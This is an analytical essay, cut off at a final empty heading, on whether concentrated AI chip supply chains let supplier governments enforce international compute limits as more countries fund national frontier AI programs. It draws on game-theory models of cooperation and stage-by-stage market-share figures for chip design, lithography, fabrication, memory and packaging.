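# Using the AI chip supply chain to enforce international agreements when many countries build their own models

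## The argument and the background it needs

Frontier AI models are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Companies in the United States and China have built nearly all of them, and governments elsewhere have begun to fund their own. A national program is a state-backed effort to build frontier models under a country's own control.

The many-programs problem is the claim that each additional national AI program makes an international AI agreement harder to reach and to enforce. Such an agreement might set a compute cap, which is an upper limit on the computing power used in one training run or held by one actor. It might instead open training runs to inspection. Either way, a country that stays outside the agreement can build the model that members have given up, and countries that expect this have less reason to sign or comply. Each new program also adds data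 centers that someone has to inspect.

Nearly all advanced AI chips depend on a few firms in a few countries. One reply to the problem is that the governments of those countries may be able to enforce a rule through the chips, regardless of which other countries sign. If so, the number of chip suppliers matters more than the number of national AI programs.

### Who is building, and on whose chips

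South Korea, for example, plans to put 4.7 trillion won of state equity into a model that can compete with the leading Chinese open-source ones (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). Of this, 3.9 trillion won is for 10,000 Vera Rubin GPUs from the American chip designer Nvidia, and the other 800 billion is for training data. Participating companies have to match the state's money. President Lee Jae Myung included the project in the 2027 budget he presented to the National Assembly in November 2026 (Stan, 2026, *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’*). The project is due to start in March 2027 (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*).

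An older South Korean project, running since June 2025, aims for at least 95 percent of the performance of the leading models, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. The companies in it told the government that competing at the frontier would take something more like the new project, which pools the country's resources. South Korea is a large chip exporter and is collecting more tax revenue from a chip boom, but more than four fifths of the state's stake in the new model is spent on American processors.

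Japan has committed up to 1 trillion yen (about $6.2 billion) over five years to a domestic model, including 387.3 billion yen in fiscal 2026. Chen (2026), in *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative*, described the aim as less reliance on American and Chinese AI. Noetra, the company that will build the model, has 44 investors, with Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda at its core. It will start on computers that Japan-based providers already run. For the larger models, it plans a data center with about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin GPUs, and expects to begin construction in April 2027 and operation in June 2028. The program emphasizes robots and factories, so it aims less directly at the frontier than South Korea's does, though NVIDIA (2026) advertises the data center as fit for frontier training.

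European countries have agreed to set up a joint public-private laboratory for frontier models, the European Future AI Lab. It has more than €1 billion in initial funding and should open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. In July 2026 the EU also invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories", very large data centers for AI. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, pointed out that the call is nominally worth €30 billion, but only about €1 billion of that is committed, and the chips are still American.

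In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) explain why a mid-sized country might spend this much to chase companies that are far ahead. Adopting foreign models exposes it to data theft, worse terms of trade and a possible loss of access, but holding back from them leaves its economy and defense behind. Abecassis and colleagues propose a shared program because they expect countries working alone to stay behind the frontier. A government that builds its own model to avoid depending on Washington or Beijing will not readily accept an agreement whose limits were written by either of them.

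### What the chips do and how to count them

Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built to do thousands of these calculations at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units, originally built for drawing images) and Google's TPUs. In the debate about governing them, "AI chips" usually means high-end chips made for data centers, not the processors in phones and home computers.

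Compute is computing power, and it is measured in two units with similar names. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers, and a count of FLOP measures an amount of work, such as the total used to train a model. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or a data center. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip of the mid-2020s, performs about 10^15 FLOP/s when each number takes up 16 bits of memory. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert a mixed stock of them into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the AI computing capacity of one H100, so a newer, faster chip counts as more than one.

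With these units it is easy to see why frontier training takes so many chips. Take a training run of 10^26 FLOP, a round number for illustration. A single H100 at full speed would need 10^11 seconds for it, or about 3,200 years. To finish in 100 days, which is 8.64 × 10^6 seconds, a developer needs

10^26 FLOP ÷ (10^15 FLOP/s × 8.64 × 10^6 s) ≈ 11,600 chips.

That still assumes that every chip always works at full speed, but in practice chips wait for data and for each other. If they average 40 percent of their top speed, the count rises to about 29,000. The chips also have to exchange intermediate results constantly, so developers pack them into large clusters with very fast links.

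Developers need more chips because they have scaled up training faster than hardware has improved. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that up to early 2023, the compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months, while the compute a dollar buys doubled every two to two and a half years. Over two years, training compute grew about sixteenfold, but a dollar came to buy only about twice as much. Spending therefore had to rise about eightfold, mostly to buy more chips. Running one copy of a finished model may take only a few dozen chips, but serving many users at once takes thousands.

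Few countries hold chip stocks on this scale. For October 2025, Abecassis and colleagues give 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other six members of the G7 together. The data cover AI supercomputers, not every chip in use, so the proportions are more informative than the totals. On these figures, the illustrative run above would occupy more than a third of the six countries' combined stock for over three months.

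### Four properties of compute

Developers need data, algorithms and skilled people as well as chips. The case for governing AI through chips in particular rests on Sastry and colleagues' comparison of these inputs. They named four properties that make an input governable and rated compute "high" on all four. They did not rate any other input "high" on any of them.

Compute is detectable because a frontier cluster contains tens of thousands of chips and draws tens of megawatts. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 H100s announced by Amazon's cloud business would use more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and the site planned for Japan's program is to have 140 megawatts. Such buildings need permits and power lines, and they show up on satellite images. But an owner could put a data center underground or inside another industrial plant, and satellite images don't show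 whether the machines in a building are training a model or hosting websites.

Excludability is the power to keep someone from using a thing. Whoever has a chip can exclude others by disconnecting it from the network or the power supply, and while one user occupies its capacity, nobody else can use it. Algorithms are harder to control. Once a researcher has published a method, anyone can copy it for free, and no authority can recall the copies. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Published data is nearly as hard to control.

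Compute can also be measured. Inspectors can count chips, and each chip model has a known speed, memory and bandwidth, so a treaty could set a numerical limit and a party could show that it is below that limit. There is no agreed measure of a country's research talent, however, and civil liberties rightly restrict what a government may do to control it.

The last property is a concentrated supply chain. A handful of companies dominate several steps in making an AI chip, including design, fabrication and the production of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns. New suppliers cannot enter quickly, because the EUV machines alone took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Sastry and colleagues see this concentration as supporting the other three properties, since chips from few sources are easier to count, trace and withhold.

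Nothing in this list is specific to international agreements, and much of the paper concerns what a single government could do at home. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's June 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, explicitly extends the argument to international agreements. The brief gives the independent view of the Board's scientists, not a UN position. Verifying an agreement means checking whether a party keeps to it without relying on that party's word. The Board gives five reasons to verify through compute: the same four properties, plus frontier AI's dependence on compute. It infers from concentration that a verification system could work with "buy-in from a smaller number of players".

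The Board describes two kinds of concentration. Few companies have the means to develop frontier models, and TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. National programs add developers, which is the many-programs problem, but they don't add manufacturers as long as each newcomer orders from the same factories. So as national programs spread, the inference has to rest on the concentration of manufacturing. The Board qualifies its inference by warning that smuggled chips and data-center capacity rented in another jurisdiction could each defeat such a system, and that rivals would need hardware able to detect tampering before they trusted the results.

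### The argument in five premises

Neither work sets out the whole chain of reasoning from concentrated supply to an enforceable agreement. Written out, it has five premises.

1. **A violation needs many advanced chips.** Nobody can train a model beyond the agreed limit with a small stock of AI chips, or with ordinary processors.
2. **Few suppliers make these chips, and buyers cannot replace those suppliers soon.** The supply chain has chokepoints, stages of production that buyers cannot do without and that one or a few firms control.
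3. **Suppliers can control where the chips go or what they do.** They can refuse a sale or attach conditions to it. They might also build in a hardware-enabled mechanism, a function in or attached to a chip that reports on, or limits, how the chip is used.
4. **Too few chips escape this control to allow a violation.** Some will escape, for instance through diversion, the movement of lawfully sold chips to a user or country barred from having them.
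5. **The governments of the suppliers will enforce the common rule.** A government with legal power over a firm at a chokepoint is a supplier state, and the argument needs supplier states to use that power for the agreement.

The conclusion is that the supplier states matter more to an agreement than the number of national programs does.

Suppose that the supplier states back a cap of 10^26 FLOP per training run, and that a country outside the agreement wants to train a model with ten times as much. On the assumptions used earlier (100 days, chips at 40 percent of top speed), it needs about 290,000 H100-equivalents. It cannot make them, so it places an order with one of the few firms that can. That firm's government refuses the export license, or allows the sale only if the chips report large training runs. The country turns to smugglers and to chips already in circulation, but cannot collect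 anything close to 290,000. It therefore cannot train the model, even though it has signed nothing and admitted no inspectors. If a second country tries the same thing, the same governments can restrict its purchases in the same way. Additional buyers mean more license applications to check, but the rule does not require the consent of any more governments.

The first four premises concern what supplier states are able to do, and the fifth concerns what they will choose to do. All five must hold at once for as long as the agreement is meant to last. The quantity of chips needed for a violation (premise 1) is also the quantity that must never reach any one violator (premise 4). If better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with a tenth of the compute, the leakage that would enable a violation also falls to a tenth, so smuggling could become sufficient without increasing.

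## Whose consent an agreement needs: programs, suppliers and governments

If supplier states can enforce a limit through the chip supply, an AI agreement needs the consent of fewer governments. How much this helps depends on what trouble the other governments would have caused if their consent had been needed.

### Why more parties make cooperation harder

*Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) gives three reasons why states cooperate less easily as their number grows. First, bargaining gets harder, because each government has to work out what all the others want and how they will behave. Reaching an understanding was hard enough between two governments in the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1914 it was difficult even to identify which governments mattered. Second, a larger group is more likely to include a government that cares little about the future, is too weak at home to keep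 its promises, or cannot tell whether others are keeping theirs. Third, it is harder to punish a violator without harming others. When there are only two states, one can respond to a violation by dropping its own restraint, which harms only the violator. Among twenty, the same response also harms the eighteen that did nothing wrong, and they may drop their restraint too.

All of this can happen without bad faith. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members all want what is best for everyone, and any of whom can take some action alone. If the action is harmful, but each member independently misjudges it as beneficial with probability p, the chance that at least one of N members goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. In their main illustration p is about 0.16, so the chance is about 50 percent with four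 members. With twenty, the same formula gives 97 percent. A government that sincerely believes its own frontier model would be safe is in the same position as these members. The formula also applies when any one member can block a beneficial joint project by misjudging it as harmful, for instance by refusing to ratify a treaty that takes effect only after every signatory has ratified it.

### A race with more teams

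Without an agreement, more programs might also make the race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0. Here e is the level of enmity between teams, from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

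The teams settle into a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone. The easiest case to solve is the one where nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. Gain and loss balance at

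s = μ ÷ (e × n),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With μ = 1 and e = 1, the risk of disaster is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. With e = 0.5, two teams take full precautions, while five still run a risk of 60 percent. A team with many rivals probably won't win, so it loses less, on average, by making its own victory dangerous.

Adding teams also always raises the risk when every team knows every capability. More teams can lower the risk only when each team knows just its own capability, because then only weak teams cut their precautions, and a weak team is unlikely to win in a large field. Even then, more teams raise the risk if μ is small and lower it if μ is large. On the model's formulas with e = 0.5, five teams become safer than two once μ passes about 3.8, meaning that the range of skill is nearly four times what a team gains by dropping all precautions.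 At that point the risk is only about 5 percent with either number of teams, so for these numbers adding teams starts to help only where the race was already fairly safe.

It is less clear how much of this applies to national programs. Every team in the model draws its capability from the same range, so a newcomer is as likely to lead as any other team, but South Korea's and Japan's programs start well behind. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends only on its lead over the runner-up (and on e). A program in fifth place doesn't change that lead, so it doesn't change the risk. The model therefore gives more reason to worry about programs that could catch up than about the number of programs. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams is to persuade them to merge. Refusing them chips could also reduce the number, without the need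 to persuade them.

### How many countries a treaty can hold

The race model describes what happens without a treaty. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, asks how many countries can sustain one when no outside authority enforces it. If z countries cooperate, each of them receives −c + dz, where c reflects what a country gives up by cooperating, and each country that defects receives bz. Barrett chooses the values so that a single country always does better by defecting, although every country would be better off if all cooperated. Members can threaten to stop cooperating if a country leaves, but carrying out the threat hurts them too, and it deters nobody if they would rather not carry it out. Barrett proves that full cooperation can last only if the number of countries is no larger than (b + c) ÷ d.

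With five countries, b = d = 3 and c = 4, the limit is 2.33. If all five cooperate, each receives 11. If one leaves, it receives 12 and the other four receive 8 each. The four keep cooperating because they would receive nothing if they stopped too, and the leaver can foresee this. A member of a four-country or three-country treaty gains by leaving for the same reason. In a two-country treaty, each member receives 2, and neither gains by leaving because the other would then do better to stop cooperating too. The treaty therefore has two members, and the other three countries free-ride.

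The limit varies widely with b, c and d. With b = d = 1 and c = 149, all 150 countries can sustain the treaty, but each gains only 1 from it. Barrett finds that, in general, the more there is to gain from full cooperation, the fewer countries can sustain it. This is a problem for an AI agreement if the danger is as great as its advocates believe, because the members would value restraint enough to continue with it after others had left.

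But the model assumes that nobody can exclude a free rider from the benefits. That is true of avoiding an AI disaster, but suppliers can withhold chips from a free rider. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricts trade between members and outsiders, and Barrett credits these restrictions with deterring free riding. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, show that linking trade to a shared problem can at best turn it into a coordination game, where a country wants to join as long as enough others do. Chip suppliers could likewise use access to chips to bring buyers into a treaty. They could also limit what they sell without asking buyers to join anything.

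### Four different counts

Arguments from the chip supply chain tend to run four counts together.

Each national program adds a government that might want to exceed a limit and a set of data centers to inspect. Each supplier firm adds a company that has to follow the rule. There can be more supplier firms than supplier states, because two firms in one country may answer to the same licensing office, or fewer, because one firm's product may contain parts that several governments control. States that could build a substitute supply may sell no advanced chips today, but their choices determine how long the rule can last.

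A limit on chip supply needs the consent of the supplier states. A country that starts its own AI program becomes one of them only if it also learns to make chips. A government can belong to several of the groups at once, and a supplier state with its own frontier program would have to enforce the limit on itself.

### Successive stages and competing sellers

How many suppliers must consent to an agreement depends on how they relate to one another. If every advanced chip has to pass through three stages of production, each of them a monopoly, any one of the three suppliers can stop the supply by refusing. If five firms sell interchangeable finished chips, all five have to refuse, because a buyer turned away by four of them will go to the fifth. Oye makes this point about the Cold War embargo on the Soviet Union, for which Japan and the members of NATO kept a common list of forbidden exports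 through a committee called CoCom. A single supplier that ignored the embargo could have been enough to give the Soviet Union a critical technology.

The difference is large. For illustration, suppose that each "holder", meaning whoever decides at a given point, is willing to enforce or sign with probability 0.9.

| Arrangement | What has to happen | Holders decide independently | 5% chance of a shared refusal | Holders always decide alike |
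|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three successive monopolies | At least one enforces | 1 − 0.1³ = 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| Five competing sellers | All five enforce | 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.9 |
| Twenty national programs | All twenty sign | 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.9 |

Treating the holders' decisions as independent is a simplification that makes the successive monopolies look more reliable than they are. The fourth column allows a 5 percent chance of some event, such as a general trade war, that makes every holder unwilling at once. Apart from that event, they still decide independently, and each is still willing 90 percent of the time overall. The chance for the successive monopolies drops from 0.999 to 0.95, while the chances for the five sellers and the twenty programs improve. In the last column, the chances are all the same. If three monopolies all answer to one government, there is only one decision,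 and the three stages add no protection against that government changing its mind.

One party's refusal can also make another's less likely. When four competing sellers refuse a customer, the fifth can charge almost anything, so it has more reason to sell. If no two sellers ever gave in at the same time, the chance that all five refuse would fall from 0.59 to 0.5. Programs deciding whether to sign might each wait for the rest to give something up, as Barrett's free riders do, or each might sign because the others have.

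Real supply chains mix the two patterns. If one monopolist supplies five competing sellers, chips reach the buyer only when the monopolist and at least one seller are unwilling to enforce. If their decisions are independent, the probability of this is 0.1 × 0.41, or about 4 percent, so a single upstream monopoly offsets most of the weakness among the sellers. Enforcement upstream may be slow, though, because when a company stops delivering chipmaking machines, the ones it has already delivered can keep running.

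A competing seller can defeat the embargo only if it can supply enough chips for a violation. The earlier example of a run at ten times the cap needed about 290,000 H100-equivalents, so a firm that could spare 20,000 would not be a real alternative at that scale. Whether China could serve as a second supplier likewise depends on how many chips it can export and how good they are.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares the chip supply chain with the nuclear one. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. On the same assumptions as before, the probability that every manufacturer at a stage refuses is 0.9 with one manufacturer, 0.73 with three, 0.53 with six and 0.002 with 59. These figures exaggerate the contrast,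 because manufacturers in the same country don't decide independently of their government or of each other.

A rule that rewards compliant countries with chips works only if every stage of the supply chain agrees to supply them. If each of the three monopolists independently keeps its promise to supply with probability 0.9, the buyer receives its chips with probability 0.9³, or about 0.73. Successive monopolies therefore make a promise to provide chips less credible, even as they strengthen the threat to withhold them. A government thinking of giving up its own chip industry in return for guaranteed access would have reason to consider this risk.

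### When a government can use a firm's position

So far, each holder has been able to enforce the rule if it wants to. Firms rarely turn away paying customers voluntarily, so a government has to be able to make them. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains when it can. Many economic networks run through a few hubs, because businesses prefer to connect to whatever most others already use. A state with power over a hub can collect information about its users (the "panopticon effect") or cut them off (the "chokepoint effect"). To do either, the state needs physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and its own laws and agencies suited to the task.

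They compare two networks over which the United States had different powers. SWIFT carries payment messages between banks, and by 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. It is based near Brussels, but the European Union's financial regulation was too fragmented to take much advantage of that. The EU could control SWIFT only when its member states, prodded by Washington, agreed unanimously on sanctions. The United States had a sanctions office and suitable laws, and together with its allies it could monitor the network and exclude countries from it. On the internet, the largest companies and many of the main connections were American, and US agencies gathered enormous amounts of data through them, even when allies objected. But no American institution had the authority to make those companies cut off other countries.

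Besides a chip firm on its territory, a supplier state therefore needs an export law that covers the product, and officials who can examine license applications and investigate suspicious customers. The chokepoint and panopticon effects would both be useful for an AI agreement. Refusing a license is the chokepoint effect. Sales records would provide something like the panopticon effect, because the supplier state can use them to see who is accumulating chips without needing the buyer's permission.

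Farrell and Newman expect that when hubs lie in several jurisdictions, the states concerned will need each other's help. This is clearly right for competing sellers. When the hubs are successive stages of production, they are right that guaranteeing supply takes cooperation but too pessimistic about refusing it, since one state can block the chain alone. A powerful state may also put pressure on companies outside its borders. When the United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, many of its renewed penalties applied to foreign companies, some with no presence in America. With enough pressure of this kind, one government can make another's decision for it. Fewer states then decide independently, and the outcome depends more on that one government.

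Such power has limits. The international oil market, for example, has too many suppliers for anyone to control it from a single point. Using the power also gives others a reason to escape it. America's decision to exclude ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, from global supply chains appears to have prompted China's government to reconsider its dependence on foreign chipmakers. Farrell and Newman think change would come faster if America's allies turned away, because they control many of the hubs or could credibly build alternatives.

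This is a problem for a limit on national programs. South Korea, Japan and several European countries are allies of the United States, and they have far more industrial capacity than most countries to build a substitute if they decide to. More national programs can therefore lead more states to try to make their own chips, even though the number of programs was supposed to matter less. Oye similarly warns that countries left out of an arrangement bear costs and may try to undermine it.

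### What a buyer still has to agree to

Supplier states do not need a country's consent to limit how many advanced chips it acquires. They can count sales and refuse orders beyond the limit, but they also need to know about chips the country obtains by other routes.

A limit on single training runs is different, because the supplier would have to know how the buyer uses its chips. On the assumptions used earlier, 29,000 H100s complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. Their owner could reach 10^27 FLOP, ten times the cap, by continuing the run for 1,000 days, without buying more chips. Sales records would be the same if the chips had spent that time answering users' questions.

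Telling the two apart requires information from inside the data center. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that audits by people require some access and trust, and that governments may resist them because even a site's location or capacity can reveal strategic secrets. Belfield wants to make access to advanced chips conditional on oversight, but his plan still includes regular usage reports from the largest data centers and, later, visits by inspectors, who would check for tampering and compare what they find with the reports. Hardware that reports on its own use might reduce the need for visits, but inspectors may still have to confirm that the owner hasn't interfered with it.

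Supplier states can bargain for this cooperation by selling chips only to countries that admit inspectors. A buyer that agrees in order to get the chips can withdraw its agreement after they arrive. The suppliers can then refuse its next order, but that matters much less to a country that already has enough chips for its planned training run than to one that needs a steady supply. The number of programs also matters, because each one has to open its data centers to inspectors and can later close them.

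## How concentrated AI chip production is, stage by stage

The argument's second premise is that advanced AI chips come from a few suppliers that buyers cannot soon replace. Seven industries contribute to an AI server: chip design, design software, lithography machines, wafer fabrication, memory, packaging and server assembly. Some are much more concentrated than others, and the published shares measure different things.

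### From a design to an installed server

An accelerator's designer decides how its calculating units and memory fit together, and usually owns no factory. Nvidia is the largest designer, but estimates of its share vary. It supplies about three fifths of AI computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026). Koh (2026), in *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill*, cites industry estimates of around 80 percent of high-end data-center chips, and a Chinese news report, 财联社's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), gives about 90 percent of the accelerator market. The gap is probably due mostly to Google and Amazon, which design chips largely for their own data centers, adding computing power but little sales revenue. Nvidia's high prices also raise its share of revenue above its share of computing power. An agreement would limit computing power, so the relevant figure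 is three fifths.

Engineers lay out a chip's billions of transistors with specialized software. Three companies sell most of it: Synopsys and Cadence, which are American, and Siemens EDA, a largely American business with a German owner. In May 2025 the US government began requiring licenses for their sales to China, then dropped the requirement about five weeks later as part of a trade deal. A customer that already has the software can keep using it for a while, so a cutoff at this stage takes effect slowly.

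ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of EUV lithography machines. Nikon and Canon, its Japanese competitors in older kinds of lithography, gave up on EUV. ASML gets its mirrors from Zeiss in Germany and its light sources from its own subsidiary in San Diego, so the German and US governments have some power over the machines too. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China. Reuters reported in January 2020 that the Dutch government had licensed a sale to a Chinese customer in 2018 but did not renew the license the next year after pressure from the US government. Chipmakers also need machines that deposit, etch and inspect layers of material, and most of these come from three American companies (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA) and Tokyo Electron of Japan.

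Foundries, companies that make chips to other firms' designs, use these machines to print the logic die, the part of the chip that does the calculating, on silicon wafers. TSMC took a record 72.5 percent of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9 percent and SMIC of China 5.4 percent. Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) reports the same ranking. These shares include cheap chips for cars and household appliances. Frontier accelerators use the 3- and 5-nanometer generations of manufacturing, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts TSMC's share of advanced fabrication at about 90 percent. Epoch AI estimates that foundries worldwide made 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers of these two generations in the period that supplied 2025's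 AI chips. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used about 12 percent of them, and most of the rest went into phones, personal computers and networking equipment.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked memory that sits beside the logic die and supplies it with data. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* gives SK Hynix 50 percent of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 percent and Micron 18 percent. Samsung may have taken the lead since. 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망*, reports that the research firm Bernstein put Samsung's third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion, against $7.6 billion for SK Hynix. Both companies are South Korean, so which one leads makes little difference to control of the supply. Bernstein worked out each company's sales from South Korea's regional export statistics, which it could do because the two have their plants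 in different provinces. If a research firm can follow HBM production this way, a government that can also demand the companies' order books should be able to follow it closely.

TSMC then mounts the logic die and the memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Nearly every major AI chip uses this advanced packaging, called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Epoch AI estimates that the four American designers took over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity in 2025, and over 90 percent of its HBM by value. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts the CoWoS share lower, at 80 to 85 percent, after TSMC had expanded its capacity. These are buyers' shares of consumption, whereas TSMC's 90 percent of fabrication is a seller's share. The buyers' shares show that CoWoS packaging and HBM go almost entirely into AI chips, so a government could restrict either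 without doing much harm to the phone industry.

Server assembly is the least specialized stage. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia sells some complete servers, but that other companies, such as Dell and Supermicro, assemble or sell most servers containing its chips. Taiwanese manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta do much of the physical work at plants in several countries.

| Stage | Main firms outside China | Governments with direct power over them | Time for a newcomer (rough estimate) |
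|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Broadcom and many smaller ones | Mostly the United States | 2–3 years |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | United States, Germany | 5–10 years |
| EUV machines | ASML | Netherlands; also Germany and the United States through parts | Well over 10 years |
| Advanced wafers | TSMC; Samsung and Intel far behind | Taiwan, South Korea, United States | 5–10 years |
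| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | 5 years or more |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC; smaller rivals | Taiwan | 2–5 years |
| Server assembly | Dozens | Many | Under a year |

Production is therefore limited to a few firms at the five middle stages, but not at the first or last. The reasons for this concentration differ between the middle stages. Another company would need well over a decade to reproduce ASML's machines, but a competent rival could probably enter advanced packaging within a few years, given how quickly TSMC has expanded there. TSMC raised its CoWoS packaging capacity about fivefold in two years, from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. Intel and Samsung already have packaging methods of their own.

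### How small a share would be enough

TSMC's 90 percent share does not guarantee control, because a violator needs only a small part of world output. The earlier example of a training run at ten times the agreed cap required about 290,000 H100-equivalents. If these were all actual H100s, they would take about 6,000 wafers, since roughly 60 of their logic dies fit on a wafer and some would be defective. That is less than 0.2 percent of the advanced wafers used for 2025's chips. The other foundries make about 10 percent of the total, which is more than fifty times what the violator would need.

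The order would take a somewhat larger share of memory and packaging supply. Each H100 carries 80 gigabytes of HBM, so at Epoch AI's typical price of $10 to $20 per gigabyte, the memory for the order would cost between $230 million and $460 million. That is around 1 percent of the $31.6 billion of HBM that Epoch AI counts for 2025. About 30 H100 packages fit on a CoWoS wafer, so packaging would take about 10,000 of roughly 600,000 wafers, or 1.6 percent.

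So a small supplier can still enable a violation even when the largest suppliers hold most of the market. Samsung's advanced foundry business is much smaller than TSMC's, but it could make many times the number of dies this violation requires.

### Why control moves upstream

The number of companies that would have to refuse to supply chips is growing fastest in design. 财联社 cites a count by Jon Peddie Research of about 150 companies working on more than 200 AI chip designs. AMD's quarterly data-center revenue more than doubled in a year to $6.7 billion, and The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers* reports that AMD's chips were winning over Nvidia customers even before Nvidia's chief executive resigned in November 2026. Amazon's revenue from its Trainium chips was "multiple billions" of dollars in 2025, according to Oman Observer's *Amazon and Google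 Eat Into Nvidia’s AI Chip Supremacy*. Google used to keep its TPUs in its own data centers but now also supplies them for buildings owned by the AI company Anthropic. OpenAI is developing a chip with Broadcom.

Most of these designers are American, so for now the US licensing system covers them. But a design team can work anywhere, and a national program with enough money could commission its own accelerator. If the agreement relied on designers to turn buyers away, each new designer would add another competing seller.

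But nearly all of these designers use the same factories, so a custom design brings little independence. Google decides on the overall architecture of its TPU, the best-established alternative to Nvidia's chips, but Broadcom then turns it into a physical layout and places the order with TSMC. The TPU also needs HBM from one of the same three companies and goes through the same packaging process as Nvidia's chips.

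The current shortage tests whether chip designers could go elsewhere. According to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Nvidia and Broadcom reportedly asked TSMC for more manufacturing capacity and were turned down. Analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 production from four million chips to three million, reportedly because there was too little CoWoS capacity. These are some of the world's richest companies, and they could not find another manufacturer at the scale they wanted despite having every reason to look. This is good evidence for the second premise, at least over a year or two, though it is weaker evidence about a violator that needs only 1 percent of world output and will accept slower chips.

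The shortage also means that suppliers lose little money by refusing a customer. In March 2026, when regulatory uncertainty held up sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, Nvidia moved the manufacturing capacity to its newer Vera Rubin chips, which American companies had already ordered. Refusing customers will lose suppliers more money once supply catches up with demand, which TSMC's chief executive expects in 2027. Memory supply may take longer to catch up. 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026) reports that Counterpoint expects most of the major new memory plants to start production only in 2028.

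*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) proposes an enforcement scheme based on these upstream stages. Inspectors would track every new AI chip from fabrication through packaging to installation in a monitored data center. Governments would by default refuse any transfer outside the scheme, and would halt production at any plant that inspectors could not track. In the worst case they would stop all production of new AI chips, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider feasible because so few plants are involved. They assess only technical feasibility and set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty objections, which would be severe if the halt applied to wafer fabrication. About 88 percent of advanced wafers in 2025 went to buyers other than AI chip makers, including the makers of most high-end phones. An emergency limit would work better on CoWoS packaging or HBM, because halting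 either would stop AI chip production with far less damage to other buyers.

Controls on fabrication and packaging would take effect faster than controls on lithography. Foundries make the logic dies about 16 weeks before a finished chip ships, and packaging takes place about 8 weeks before. A refusal to package would therefore reduce deliveries within about two months. A cutoff by ASML, which supplies the lithography machines, would reduce them only gradually, as existing plants ran short of its parts and maintenance.

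Governments that control chips upstream would learn less about where they end up. TSMC knows whose design it is packaging and how many chips it has made, but it doesn't deal with the companies that eventually install them. Designers, server makers and cloud providers know much more about those companies. Epoch AI calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, measured in H100-equivalents, at the end of 2025, so a large part of it would be easy to locate. To track the rest, supplier states could let TSMC package chips only for designers that report their buyers. TSMC's monopoly would give those governments the leverage to get this information from designers.

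### The foreign direct product rule

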